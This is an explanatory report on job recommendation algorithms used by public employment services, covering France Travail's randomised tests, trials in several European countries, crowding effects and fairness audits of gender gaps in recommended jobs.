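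There were too few hires to draw firm conclusions. The researchers recorded three in the first test. The published rates imply about 30 in the second, with only one in the rule-based group, about 13 in the mixture group, 10 in the application model group and four in the revised Vadore group. Each of the last three groups had about four times as many people as the rule-based group. The mixture's hiring rate was about three times that of the rules, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The revised Vadore had the same hiring rate as the rules, although it drew nearly twice as many applications.

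Both tests compared lists with one another and had no group without recommendations, so they cannot show whether receiving any list helps people find work. They also covered a single email and only the jobseekers who chose to take part, about a fifth of those invited.

The team registered the first test's groups and outcomes a week before it began (Bied, 2022, *Designing job recommendation algorithms for job seekers*), but registered the second test more than two years after it had finished (Bied, 2025, *Designing Job Recommendation Algorithms for Job Seekers*). The 2026 paper describes the second test's outcomes as preregistered, but a registration made so late cannot rule out that the researchers chose them after seeing the data.

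### Scoring the lists with the index

Because hires were so rare, Bied and colleagues also compared the 2023 lists using estimates of p and a, based on the algorithms' scores and participants' behaviour. They used half of the participants to fit the formulas and the other half to score the lists, and repeated this with 500 random splits. For comparison, they worked out which ten vacancies each person would have seen if the index had ranked every available vacancy.

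| List | Estimated p | Estimated a | Index (× 10,000) | Share of the best possible index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.43% | 0.25% | 0.32 | 24% |
| XGBoost | 1.14% | 0.49% | 0.83 | 61% |
| Original Vadore | 1.38% | 0.44% | 0.85 | 63% |
| Mixture with revised Vadore | 1.54% | 0.55% | 0.99 | 73% |
| Application model | 1.36% | 0.68% | 1.12 | 83% |
| Revised Vadore | 1.87% | 0.60% | 1.22 | 91% |
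| Ranked by the index itself | 1.94% | 0.66% | 1.35 | 100% |

The gap between the rules and the newer models is large, and the ratings and applications also support it. The order of the top two is less certain. There were only about 30 hires, so each estimate of p is based on about 15 hires, and the published range for the revised Vadore's p, from 1.86% to 1.88%, looks much too narrow. The estimate of p also depends heavily on the revised Vadore's score, because it was the only score that clearly predicted hires in that calculation, and this favours the list ranked by it. In the recorded hires, the application model did slightly better than the revised Vadore.

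The tests support the model's account of how people decide to apply more firmly. The researchers pooled the two tests and used the random assignment of lists to separate the effect of a vacancy's features from differences between people. Participants were more likely to apply when a vacancy fitted their criteria better and when their predicted chance of being hired was higher. In the simplest estimate, raising the predicted chance from 2% to 5% increased the application rate by about 0.4 percentage points. Records of ordinary use of the service's website gave similar results.

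### Do jobseekers know their chances?

The index assumes that Elena knows p when she decides whether to apply. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, asked French jobseekers how likely an application in their target occupation was to lead to a job offer. Those they classed as pessimists put it at 20.5% on average, and the rest, classed as optimists, at 30.9%. In the service's records that Bied and colleagues used to turn Vadore's scores into hiring chances, 4.4% of applications led to a hire. Even the pessimists' estimate was more than four times the recorded rate, although the figures come from different people and years, and some offers do not end in a recorded hire.

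Job seekers also misjudge their overall prospects, with some overestimating them and others underestimating them. The optimists expected a 59% chance of finding work within three months, but 31% of them found it. The pessimists expected a 16% chance, and 19% found work.

Such errors distort the index because it treats every application as a sign that applying is worthwhile. Suppose a job would be worth four points more to Elena than continuing to search, applying takes away 0.1 points and rejection takes away nothing more. If she thinks her chance is 20%, she expects to gain 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 points and applies. If her real chance is 2%, she loses 0.1 − 0.08 = 0.02 points on average. The index can never be negative, so it would still count this vacancy as a benefit. The error would be largest for attractive jobs that many people apply for with little chance of success.

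Bied and colleagues consider jobseekers who misjudge which vacancies are available. The best ranking is then the same, and recommendations have the added benefit of showing people what is on offer. This case does not cover jobseekers who misjudge their chance of success for a particular vacancy. The pooled results suggest that people have some sense of which jobs are more realistic, since they applied more often where the predicted chance was higher. Participants in the first test also rated their own chances for two vacancies, and comparing those ratings with the predicted chances would test the assumption more directly.

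Telling jobseekers their real chances might not help all of them. Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026), in *Biases-Informed Job Search Guidance*, estimated what would happen if jobseekers learned how often they could expect offers. Pessimists would search 34% more intensively, and their chance of finding work within three months would rise by 1.3 percentage points. Optimists would accept lower wages, which would help them find work sooner, but they might also search less, so the overall effect on them could be positive or negative.

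The model also assumes that people do not become choosier when recommendations improve. Bied and colleagues show that if they do, the gain from a good list is smaller, but a list that helps in the simple model still helps. The index may then no longer give exactly the best ranking.

### Employers and other jobseekers

The index counts only what the jobseeker gains. A service may also want to fill vacancies, reduce spending on benefits or get as many people as possible into work. A service with this last aim would rank the clinic above the hotel in Elena's example, because the clinic has slightly higher expected hires. The index also does not rank a receptionist vacancy any higher when it has been open for six months, though filling it would help its employer more than another applicant would help an employer with a popular vacancy.

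A further project with France Travail will look at employers. J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market*, a project description from a research network that runs randomised trials, says the researchers will examine whether better recommendations lead employers to post more vacancies and whether the system suggests the same candidates too often.

Ignoring competition is a more serious problem, because it can make the estimates of p wrong. The model ranks vacancies separately for each jobseeker, as if nobody else were seeing the same vacancies. Suppose the clinic's vacancy appears on many lists and 40 people apply, each with an estimated 5% chance. Those estimates add up to 40 × 0.05 = 2 expected hires, but there is only one job, so at least some of them must be too high. The error grows as the service sends more people to the clinic.

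This may matter little in a single email to a small share of a region's jobseekers, but it would matter more if the service sent lists to everyone every week. Even without recommendations, a few vacancies attract most applications, according to *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France* (Nathan, 2025). The research team is therefore running a larger trial, due to end on 31 December 2026. It sends weekly lists to 25% of jobseekers in some local labour markets, 90% in others and none in a control group of markets.

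One remedy is to choose all the lists together and limit how often each vacancy appears. Some people would then see jobs with a lower index, but they would have a more realistic chance of getting them. Employers with few applicants would also get more applications. Bied and colleagues left this out of the 2026 model, so their estimates of how close each list comes to the best possible one apply only when few people receive recommendations.

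## Whether recommendations help people find work

France Travail's two tests had no control group without recommendations, but other randomised trials in Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Sweden and France have included one. Researchers choose by lottery who gets recommendations, so that the two groups are alike on average, and then compare how many people in each group find work. The estimated gains range from nothing to almost 10%, and the Danish results suggest that the gain depends heavily on how many other jobseekers get the same advice.

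### Suggesting other occupations

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2019), in *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost*, tested whether a search site could persuade people to look beyond their usual kind of work. The researchers invited 300 British jobseekers to 12 weekly sessions in a computer room, where they searched for real vacancies. After three weeks, half got a new search page that suggested related occupations and listed the vacancies in them. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Providing low-cost labor market information to assist jobseekers*, some suggestions came from records of people's moves between occupations, and others from O*NET's lists of occupations that need similar skills.

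In a trial by Belot and colleagues, people who saw job suggestions considered a wider range of jobs and had more interviews. The effects were strongest among people who otherwise searched narrowly and had been out of work for a few months. The trial was too small to measure the effect on employment. If 40% of people find work, two groups of 150 will differ by more than five percentage points by chance alone in over a third of such trials.

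Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) built occupational suggestions into an online job search platform for long-term unemployed people. In *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, they report large positive effects on finding a stable job and on earning more than a set amount. Participants searched in more occupations and found more jobs in the ones the platform suggested.

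*The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) covered all 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefit in Denmark on 17 March 2019. The researchers added a small panel to the opening page of the employment service's website, which benefit recipients must log in to at least once a week. They randomly assigned people to see up to three alternative occupations, the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations already on their profile, both, or only general information about the site. The suggestions came from a simple count of the jobs that unemployed people from each occupation had most often moved into between 2013 and 2016.

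The panel changed people's applications only slightly. Over four weeks, the suggestions raised the share of applications going to the suggested occupations from 26.5% to 27.1%. The vacancy count led people to concentrate their applications a little more on occupations already on their profile. Over the following year, people who saw the vacancy count earned 1.9% more than the control group. People who saw the suggestions earned 2.4% more in the first six months, but this gain faded, and showing both had no clear effect. These are national averages, and the effects differed greatly between areas.

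*Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in the Netherlands with people looking for work in occupations that had few vacancies per jobseeker. The trial's registration, *Occupational advice for job seekers in the Netherlands* (2025), describes a personal email that suggested other occupations and gave their prospects. After 18 months, employment, hours and income were 5% to 6% higher among unemployed recipients in markets with lasting shortages of jobs. The average gain across all recipients may be lower.

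Job recommendations can be based on a person's last job or on their skills. In *Helping Jobseekers with Recommendations Based on Skill Profiles or Past Experience*, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025) compared the two in a Swiss trial that assessed the skills of over 1,250 participants at the start. Among people with little experience, skill-based recommendations worked especially well for those whose previous job had suited them badly, while experience-based ones may have slowed job finding for those whose previous job had suited them well. The trial is small for comparisons between such narrow groups. In the first version of the paper, Bächli and colleagues reported that both kinds of recommendation improved job finding on average, but in the October 2025 version they write only that both "tend to" do so.

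### Suggesting vacancies, firms or more effort

The Swedish system recommends individual vacancies based on people's clicks on the public job board. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot randomised both jobseekers and vacancies, so they could track particular pairs of jobseeker and vacancy as well as individual jobseekers. Jobseekers who got recommendations clicked on and applied to the recommended jobs more often. Their employment was 0.6% higher over the next six months, or about 503 people in work for every 500 in a control group of the same size. Recommending a vacancy also raised the chance that the person would work at that workplace by 5%, which is compatible with the smaller overall effect because that chance is tiny to begin with.

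Services can also direct jobseekers to firms that hire without advertising. Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, did this in France with about 800,000 jobseekers and 40,000 establishments. The rate of finding short-term contracts rose by 1%. The overall gain was small because people sent only a few more applications to the recommended firms, although each was 2.7 times as likely to succeed as an application to the average firm.

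Another French trial, with 212,277 people, encouraged jobseekers to visit a website that offered search tips and suggested occupations and places. In *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues found modest changes in how people searched. Altmann and colleagues, reviewing that trial, report no effect on employment.

The newest French trial tested whether different people need different advice. In October 2023, Crépon and colleagues enrolled 52,465 jobseekers through an online survey and sorted them into the optimists and pessimists described earlier, by how far they seemed to misjudge their chances. A fifth of each group were controls, and the rest could see a message at the end of the survey. The message for optimists listed four related occupations. Pessimists got either the same kind of message or a motivational one, which included the fact that half of jobseekers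 search for at least ten hours a week. If the lowest wage a pessimist would accept was below the median for similar people, the motivational message also gave that median as a wage to aim for.

The suggestions raised applications to advertised vacancies by 11% among optimists who already applied through France Travail's site, but optimists as a whole were no more likely to find work within a year. In the control group, 40.7% of pessimists started a job within that time. The motivational message raised this share by 2.2 percentage points and the suggestions raised it by 1.8 points, though the effect of the suggestions is significant only at the 10% level. People who found work after seeing the suggestions were also slightly less likely to have a permanent contract. A service that judged the suggestions by applications alone would have concluded that they helped the optimists and did little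 for the pessimists.

| Trial | Participants | What they saw | Effect on search | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, weekly sessions | 300 jobseekers | Related occupations | Wider search, more interviews | Too small to measure |
| Britain, search platform | Long-term unemployed people | Related occupations | More occupations searched | More stable jobs, higher earnings |
| Denmark | 92,098 benefit recipients | Occupations, vacancy counts or both | Small shifts between occupations | Earnings up 1.9% with vacancy counts, no clear change over a year with the others |
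| Netherlands | Jobseekers in occupations with few vacancies | Other occupations and their prospects | More varied occupations among those hired | Employment, hours and income up 5–6% in the weakest markets |
| Switzerland | Over 1,250 jobseekers | Jobs based on experience or tested skills | – | Job finding tended to rise |
| Sweden | Users of the public job board | Individual vacancies | More clicks and applications | Employment up 0.6% |
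| France, firms | About 800,000 jobseekers | Firms likely to hire | Slightly more applications to these firms | Short-term job finding up 1% |
| France, website | 212,277 jobseekers | Tips, occupations and places | Modest changes | None found |
| France, messages | 52,465 jobseekers | Occupations or a motivational message | More applications or more hours of search, depending on the group | Up about 2 points for pessimists, none for optimists |

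The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable. They cover periods from 6 to 18 months, and an increase of 2 percentage points from 40.7% is a relative increase of about 5%.

### Being offered advice and using it

Most of these figures compare everyone who got an offer of advice with everyone who did not, whether or not they read it. This is the effect of the offer. The effect on people who use the advice is larger, because the average for the whole group includes people who ignored it:

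effect of using the advice = effect of the offer ÷ share of people who took it up.

In the French message trial, 63% of pessimists and 66% of optimists agreed to see their message. Among pessimists who saw it, the motivational message therefore raised the chance of finding work by about 2.2 ÷ 0.63 = 3.5 percentage points. This assumes that the offer itself had no effect on people who declined, which is reasonable because they saw the same page as the control group.

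A service that plans to message everyone should expect the 2.2-point effect. The 3.5-point effect applies only to people willing to read the message, and the trial does not show how the others would react if a caseworker insisted that they read it. Altmann and colleagues cite a study in which a requirement to search more broadly may have reduced job finding.

The difference between the effect of offering a service and the effect of using it matters most when few people take up the offer. Suppose that encouraging people to visit a website raises the share who use it by ten percentage points, and that using the site raises a person's chance of finding a job by two points. The offer would then raise employment by only 0.2 points, which is hard to detect even in a large trial. The French website may therefore have helped some of its users.

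In the British trial with long-term unemployed people, participants could see suggestions only when they searched on the platform, and some never searched. An earlier version of the paper reports significant effects among those who searched at least once. This comparison is fair if the suggestions did not affect who came to the platform, which is likely, since no one saw them before searching.

In the Netherlands, most people opened the message with the suggestions. Some recipients also got a link to a motivational video, but few watched it, so the trial can't show whether such a video would help. In Denmark, the panel appeared at every login, and researchers could not tell whether people read it.

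### Who gains

People looking for work in crowded occupations seem to gain most from suggestions of other occupations. The Dutch gains were in markets with few jobs. In the parts of Denmark where few people received advice, the suggestions increased working hours about four times as much for people whose occupations had few vacancies per jobseeker as for the rest. Crépon and colleagues also found that the people who benefited most faced fewer vacancies per jobseeker in their main occupation. The three results are more convincing together than any one alone because they come from different countries and methods.

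The Danish vacancy counts worked better for people who had been unemployed for longer than the median of 109 days. Gains also rose with time out of work in the British platform trial. In Sweden, gains were larger for people who were unemployed, had less education or were willing to search over a wide area. The Swedish job board also serves people who already have jobs, and recommendations probably make less difference to their employment.

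Narrow searchers gained most in the first British trial. In France, optimists who already thought they had a fair chance in other occupations sent about 45% more applications to the suggested occupations, while optimists who saw few chances outside their usual work did not respond. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because someone can search narrowly and still believe that other jobs are possible. Crépon and colleagues also found that the suggestions hardly changed people's beliefs about their chances, and they conclude that the suggestions mainly reminded people of options they had not been pursuing. In that case, suggesting clinic work to Elena may help only if she already thinks a clinic might hire her.

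The French motivational message raised employment by 2.9 percentage points among pessimists who had been searching for less than ten hours a week, and by 0.7 points among those who had been searching for longer. This fits the message's purpose, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Among pessimists who had set themselves a low minimum wage and found work, pay was also about 4% higher relative to that minimum. However, Crépon and colleagues describe a German study in which information about wages led people to hold out for more pay and take longer to find work.

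### Ten applicants and one job

Displacement occurs when jobseekers who get help gain at the expense of others competing for the same jobs. Suppose ten receptionists apply for one hotel job and each has a 10% chance of getting it. The employment service helps five of them with their applications, which raises their chances to 15% each and lowers the other five's to 5%. A trial comparing the two groups would find that the help tripled people's chances, although the hotel still hires one person. If the service helped all ten, each would have a 10% chance again.

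Recommendations can do better than this if they send people to vacancies that would otherwise stay empty. Suppose all ten apply to the hotel and nobody applies to a clinic that also needs a receptionist. If the service suggests the clinic to Elena alone, she gets that job, and the other nine each have an 11% chance at the hotel. Two people find work instead of one. If the service suggests the clinic to all ten and they all switch, the hotel has no applicants, so only one person finds work and Elena is no better off than before.

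Trials that compare individuals can't detect whether the people they help into work take jobs that others would have got. Crépon and colleagues estimate that their motivational message put about 200 more people into work. They apply the gain of 2.9 percentage points among people who had searched little to all 6,800 pessimists in the group that got the message. The average gain of 2.2 points would give about 150. Neither figure subtracts the jobs that other people may have lost as a result.

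### What happened as more Danes got advice

Altmann and colleagues designed their trial to measure these side effects. They divided Denmark's 98 municipalities into three groups. Nobody got advice in ten municipalities, about 60% of jobseekers did in 44, and about 90% did in the other 44. People also look for work in neighbouring municipalities, so the researchers calculated the share of jobseekers with advice across each municipality and those bordering it. This share ranged from 10% to 91%.

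In areas where fewer than 50% of job seekers received advice, people who saw either the suggestions or the vacancy counts worked about 9.5% more hours and earned about 8.5% more over the year than people without advice in similar areas. Where the share was between 50% and 75%, only the vacancy counts had a clear effect, of about 2% on earnings. Above 75%, no kind of advice had any benefit.

People without advice earned no less, and if anything slightly more, in areas where more people had advice. The applications provide a possible explanation. Where few people had advice, those who did applied in occupations with fewer applicants per vacancy. As the share with advice rose, they increasingly competed with one another in the same occupations, while people without advice faced less competition in theirs, as in the example of the hotel and the clinic.

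The researchers' estimates also allow a rough calculation of the total gain. They fitted a straight line to the relationship between earnings and the share of people with advice. On average over the three kinds of advice, the results in kroner per year, compared with an area where nobody has advice, are

gain with advice = 17,363 − 16,224 × share,

gain without advice = 7,915 × share.

| Share of jobseekers with advice | Gain for a person with advice | Gain for a person without | Average gain for all jobseekers |
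|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13,300 | 2,000 | 4,800 |
| 50% | 9,300 | 4,000 | 6,600 |
| 75% | 5,200 | 5,900 | 5,400 |
| 100% | 1,100 | – | 1,100 |

The average gain is largest when about half of jobseekers get advice, at roughly 4.5% of average earnings, and nearly disappears when everyone does. These figures are uncertain because the benefit to people without advice is significant only at the 10% level, no area had 100% coverage, and the low-coverage results depend on few places. In every municipality that had any advice, at least about 60% of jobseekers got it, so nearly all the people with advice in low-coverage areas must have lived next to one of the ten municipalities without it. Altmann and colleagues did check people who were unemployed a year earlier and found no significant difference in earnings between the areas.

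In Sweden, by contrast, Le Barbanchon and colleagues found only limited crowding. One possible reason is that the Swedish system uses each person's own clicks to choose among individual vacancies, which should spread people out more than in Denmark, where people with the same occupation on their profile saw suggestions from the same list of five. The Swedish gain is also so small that crowding would be hard to measure. If competition cancelled half of it, the loss would be 0.3%.

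A service using the Danish system could limit advice to the people who gain most, such as those in crowded occupations. It could also vary the advice given to people with the same profile.

### Spreading recommendations by optimal transport

Optimal transport is a mathematical method for doing this across all jobseekers at once. It began as the problem of moving goods from several places to several others at the lowest total cost. Here the "goods" are recommendations, and the service wants to place them where they fit best without sending too many to one vacancy. If S(i, j) is the score of vacancy j for jobseeker i, and π(i, j) is the number of times the service recommends j to i, the method finds the π that maximises

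sum over all i and j of π(i, j) × S(i, j),

while each jobseeker receives a fixed number of recommendations and each vacancy appears no more than a fixed number of times. A common variant adds a term that rewards spreading recommendations evenly. The service sets the strength of this term, and a stronger one produces more variety and a lower total score.

Suppose three jobseekers each get one recommendation. The table gives the invented chance that each employer would find each person suitable.

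| | Hotel reception | Clinic front desk | Car-hire counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Tomas | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Nadia | 20% | 50% | 10% |

An ordinary recommender shows the clinic job to Elena, Tomas and Nadia. Their average score is 57%, but at most one of them can get the job. The chance that the clinic finds at least one of them suitable is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.92. If each vacancy may be recommended only once, the best plan is to recommend the hotel to Elena, the car-hire firm to Tomas and the clinic to Nadia. The average score falls to 47%, but the expected number of hires rises from 0.92 to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.4.

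Elena and Tomas each see their second-best vacancy so that Nadia, who has no good alternative, can see the clinic job. A service would have to decide whether it may withhold the vacancy where Elena has the best chance. Longer lists reduce the problem, because a person who misses one vacancy still sees several other good ones.

Real services have far more vacancies to recommend. In the typical French test week described earlier, ten recommendations for each of 400,000 jobseekers would make four million, or 57 for each of the 70,000 vacancies. If people applied to 0.6% of the vacancies they saw, as they did with the revised Vadore, each vacancy would get about 0.3 applications from these lists on average, so there would be little competition. But if half of the recommendations went to the 700 most popular vacancies, each of those would appear on about 2,860 lists and get about 17 applications.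 The service would then need to limit how often it recommended only the most popular vacancies, and most people's lists would change little.

The loss of match quality from spreading recommendations over more vacancies is known mainly from offline tests. Versions of Nathan and colleagues' model that did this had 12% to 22% lower recall@10 than the original. This probably overstates the harm to jobseekers, because the test rewards a model for listing the vacancies people applied to, including those with far too many applicants.

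The French trial with firms is the nearest thing to a field test of spreading recommendations. Behaghel and colleagues chose recommendations to maximise total potential employment rather than each person's own chance. Their 1% gain comes from the whole design, so it does not show how much the spreading contributed. No published trial seems to have compared how many people found work with spread and unspread lists.

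### Whether more accurate models lead to more jobs

No trial has yet shown that a recommender with higher offline accuracy gets more people into work. The closest attempt is the French comparison of algorithms, in which the revised Vadore did not lead to a higher hiring rate than the rules. That test recorded too few hires to settle the question, and Bied and colleagues did not design it to measure effects on employment at scale.

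Results from the other trials do not suggest that sophistication matters most. The Danish vacancy counts involve no ranking or prediction about the individual, yet where few people had advice, they raised earnings as much as the suggestions did. Those suggestions were based only on counts of past moves. The Swedish system, which learns from millions of clicks, produced a much smaller gain. But the Danish participants were all unemployed and had to log in every week, so the two trials cannot show which method is better.

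Some evidence suggests that good predictions make applications more likely to succeed. In the French trial with firms, applications to the firms the model chose succeeded much more often, though part of that difference may come from who decided to apply. The total effect was small because few people acted on the advice. For a system like this, persuading more people to apply could help more than improving the model.

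Differences between algorithms are also very hard to detect. For a trial to have an 80% chance of finding a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

people per group = 15.7 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the share who find work. If p is 40%, the whole Swedish gain of 0.6% is a difference of 0.24 percentage points, and detecting it takes about 650,000 people per group. The difference between two good algorithms would be smaller still, so the trial would have to be even larger. Researchers may have to rely on applications and interviews, although the French optimists show that more applications do not always lead to more jobs.

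An accurate model can also do harm if it recommends the same vacancies to everyone, and offline tests don't detect this because they score each person separately. The trial of weekly lists now running in France should show how employment changes as more jobseekers in an area receive them, but it will not show whether a more accurate list would have worked better.

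## Unequal job recommendations

Recommendations can help two people find work equally quickly and still lead one of them to a worse job. For example, a woman might see part-time reception jobs near her home, while a man with the same experience sees full-time jobs as a front-office manager. He will probably earn more, and neither will know that their lists differed. This can happen even if the system doesn't record sex, origin or age.

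### How the lists come to differ

Other entries in a jobseeker's file often reveal characteristics such as sex. *Fairness in job recommendations* (Bied, Gaillac and colleagues, 2023) audited a version of MUSE, the French model with separate blocks for geography and skills, that was not given jobseekers' sex. A separate model could correctly guess the sex of about 88% of jobseekers from details such as their education, desired occupation and pay, and whether they wanted part-time work. MUSE also received the text of each jobseeker's CV and their number of children.

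An entry that reveals another characteristic is called a proxy. Names and spoken languages in a CV can be proxies for a migration background (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*), and work experience can be a proxy for age (de Ruijt and Bhulai). MUSE's data include a person's years of experience, the number of languages they speak and whether they live in a poor urban area that the state has singled out for help.

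A model that learns from past hires will use proxies for traits such as gender if they help it predict whom employers choose. Fabris and colleagues report that most field experiments find discrimination against women in male-dominated jobs and against men in female-dominated ones. If employers have rarely hired mothers for night shifts, the model will rank night shifts lower for people with children, including those who want them. Skills can have a similar effect because a skills profile largely reflects earlier jobs, so a woman who has only worked in care will match care vacancies best.

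Points-based rules can also produce unequal lists, because they depend on what people enter on the form. If Elena sets a low minimum wage because she expects little, a poorly paid job meets that criterion just as a better-paid one does. A travel limit of ten kilometres may cover hundreds of vacancies in a city but only five in a village. The same limit can also disadvantage ethnic minorities where discrimination has shaped which neighbourhoods people live in and which neighbourhoods have good public transport.

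### Three standards of fairness

Suppose 100 women and 100 men with the same qualifications are looking for reception work. Sixty of the women and 20 of the men will travel no more than ten kilometres. Jobs within that distance pay €14 an hour, and those farther away pay €16. The service shows the more distant jobs only to people willing to travel to them.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10 km limit, and pay of their recommended jobs | 60, €14 | 20, €14 |
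| People who will travel further, and pay of their recommended jobs | 40, €16 | 80, €16 |
| Average pay of recommended jobs | €14.80 | €15.60 |
| People who found work | 40 | 50 |
| Of these, people whose job was in their top ten | 12 | 15 |
| Recall@10 | 30% | 30% |

These lists fail the first standard, equal average pay of recommended jobs, because the jobs recommended to women pay 5% less. They meet the second, equal pay among people with similar qualifications and preferences, because women and men with the same travel limit see jobs with the same pay. They also meet the third, equal recall@k, because the system predicted the jobs women took as well as it predicted the jobs men took.

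The first two standards conflict here. To equalise average pay without changing the men's lists, the service would have to raise the average for the 60 women with a ten-kilometre limit to €15.33. Two thirds of the jobs it showed them would then be further away than they said they would travel. Men with the same limit would still see €14 jobs, so the lists would fail the second standard.

Recall does not measure pay. If employers had always steered women into the worst-paid reception jobs, a model that predicted this perfectly would have the same recall for both sexes. The second standard depends heavily on what counts as a preference. If the women set short travel limits because they collect children from school, a service has to decide whether to respect this as a choice or try to offset it as a disadvantage.

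### The audit of the French recommender

Bied and colleagues applied all three standards to MUSE, which France Travail was not using for live recommendations. They trained it on 241,715 hires in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region and tested it on another 44,277. They then looked at the first job on the list for each of the 358,682 people registered in one week of April 2022.

To compare similar people, they used 15 or so search criteria and qualifications, including the desired occupation, the lowest acceptable wage, the maximum commute, experience and skills. One model used these to predict the pay of the recommended job, and another to predict the chance that the person was a woman. They then estimated the gap from what the two models could not explain:

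pay − predicted pay = gap × (woman − predicted chance of being a woman) + error,

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. The method needs women and men with similar files, so they left out anyone whose predicted chance was below 5% or above 95%, about a third of the total. The table shows how women's recommended jobs differed from men's.

| Feature of the recommended job | All jobseekers | Those with comparable files | Comparable files, adjusted for criteria and qualifications |
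|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Permanent contract (percentage points) | −4.0 | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Male-dominated occupation (percentage points) | −41.1 | −21.9 | −3.3 |
| Distance from home (km) | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| Fit with the person's own criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

The lists are unequal by the first standard. A 2.3% gap is about €40 on a monthly salary of €1,800. The lists differ most in the kind of work they recommend. Women's lists are far less likely than men's to begin with a job in an occupation where women make up under 20% of jobseekers.

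The second standard gives a much smaller gap, but its size is uncertain. Bied and colleagues report that 17% of the pay gap is unexplained, comparing an adjusted gap of 0.4% with the raw gap of 2.3% for all jobseekers. Among people with comparable files, the raw gap is 1.6%, so about a quarter is unexplained. The result also depends on the method used to predict pay and sex. The 0.4% comes from random forests, which average many decision trees. With XGBoost, the adjusted pay gap is 1.0%, and the gap in male-dominated occupations rises from 3.3 to 11 points. Bied and colleagues call these results consistent, and the direction is the same, but the results do not show whether the adjusted pay gap is closer to a quarter or two thirds of the raw one.

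Women's recommended jobs also fit their search criteria slightly less well than men's do. The fit score averages five yes-or-no checks, on occupation, pay, contract, hours and travel, so a gap of 0.028 means about one extra missed criterion for every seven women. This gap is harder to defend than the others because it cannot result from the system following women's stated wishes.

Women do better on the third standard. The top 20 recommendations included the job taken for 36.6% of the women hired and 33.3% of the men, and women's recall was higher at every list length tested. This is probably because women more often take jobs close to home, and distance is one of the model's best predictors. The same system is therefore unfair to women by the first standard, slightly unfair to them by the second, and slightly unfair to men by the third.

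### Compared with applications and hires

A recommender could widen existing inequality or repeat it. To find out which, Bied and colleagues compared the gaps in recommendations to people who had found work with the gaps in the jobs those people got. For a smaller group, they also compared the gaps in recommendations with the gaps in the jobs people applied for. All gaps are adjusted for criteria and qualifications.

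| Women compared with men | Jobs they got | Recommendations to the same people | Jobs they applied for | Recommendations to the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −1.0% | −0.5% | −1.2% | −1.1% |
| Weekly hours | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Permanent contract (points) | −3.4 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Male-dominated occupation (points) | −14.1 | −5.8 | −14.2 | −6.7 |
| Distance (km) | −1.7 | +0.5 | −4.3 | +0.5 |

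Except for distance, the recommendations were no more unequal than the hires or the applications. They were clearly less unequal for occupations and hours, while the differences for pay and contracts could be due to chance. Women got and applied for jobs closer to home than similar men did, but the model recommended them jobs slightly further away. Its recommendations do not seem to fully reflect what women wanted, even though it had data on their maximum commute.

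Hires are a weak benchmark because they already include any discrimination by employers. The comparison with applications is more informative because employers do not decide who applies. If the model had learned employers' bias on top of jobseekers' choices, the gaps in its recommendations should have been larger than those in applications, and they were not. But both comparisons cover only people who found work, so the audit cannot show how the jobs recommended to people who stayed unemployed compare with the jobs they wanted.

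The gaps could also change if a service used the model for years. Its recommendations would influence who gets which job, and the next version would learn from those hires. Forster and colleagues argue that services should monitor fairness over time because effects may accumulate as people receive more recommendations.

### Gaps in other recommenders

*Closing the Gender Wage Gap* (Rus, Luppes and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study of Dutch CVs, found a similar pay gap with a much simpler method. It used about 900,000 CVs from a recruitment company and inferred sex from first names. After all names, addresses, dates and employers were removed, a model could still tell women's CVs from men's with an AUC of 0.94. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen woman's CV as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man's, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

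The researchers matched each of 10,000 of the CVs to the vacancy with the most similar text. Women's matches paid €25.28 an hour on average and men's €26.09, a difference of about €1,680 a year. The median gap was only €0.22 an hour, so a minority of well-paid matches accounts for much of the average gap. The method did not account for where people lived or what hours they wanted, and it gave each person only one vacancy, so it is a weaker guide to what jobseekers would see than the French audit.

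Some recommenders do use declared sex. Zhang and Kuhn (2024), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created male and female profiles that were otherwise identical on China's four largest job boards. Jobs recommended to the women paid 0.2% less and asked for 0.9% less experience. The adverts for these jobs also had slightly more stereotypically female content, such as requests for patience or beauty. Most of the difference came from the boards matching adverts to the sex declared in new CVs. The experiment excludes the effects of part-time work, children and career history, which helps explain why its gap is so much smaller than the French one. The results also suggest that deleting the sex field would help more on the Chinese boards than in France, where the model never had it.

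Services hope that matching on skills will help people move between occupations. Adhikari, Vethman and colleagues (2023), in *Gender mobility in the labor market with skills-based matching models*, tested whether it would also help them leave occupations dominated by one sex. They took five work activities at random from each O\*NET occupation and used nine models to find the ten most similar occupations. They compared the share of women in the original occupation with the average share in the ten suggestions. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.72, where 0 would mean no relation between the two.

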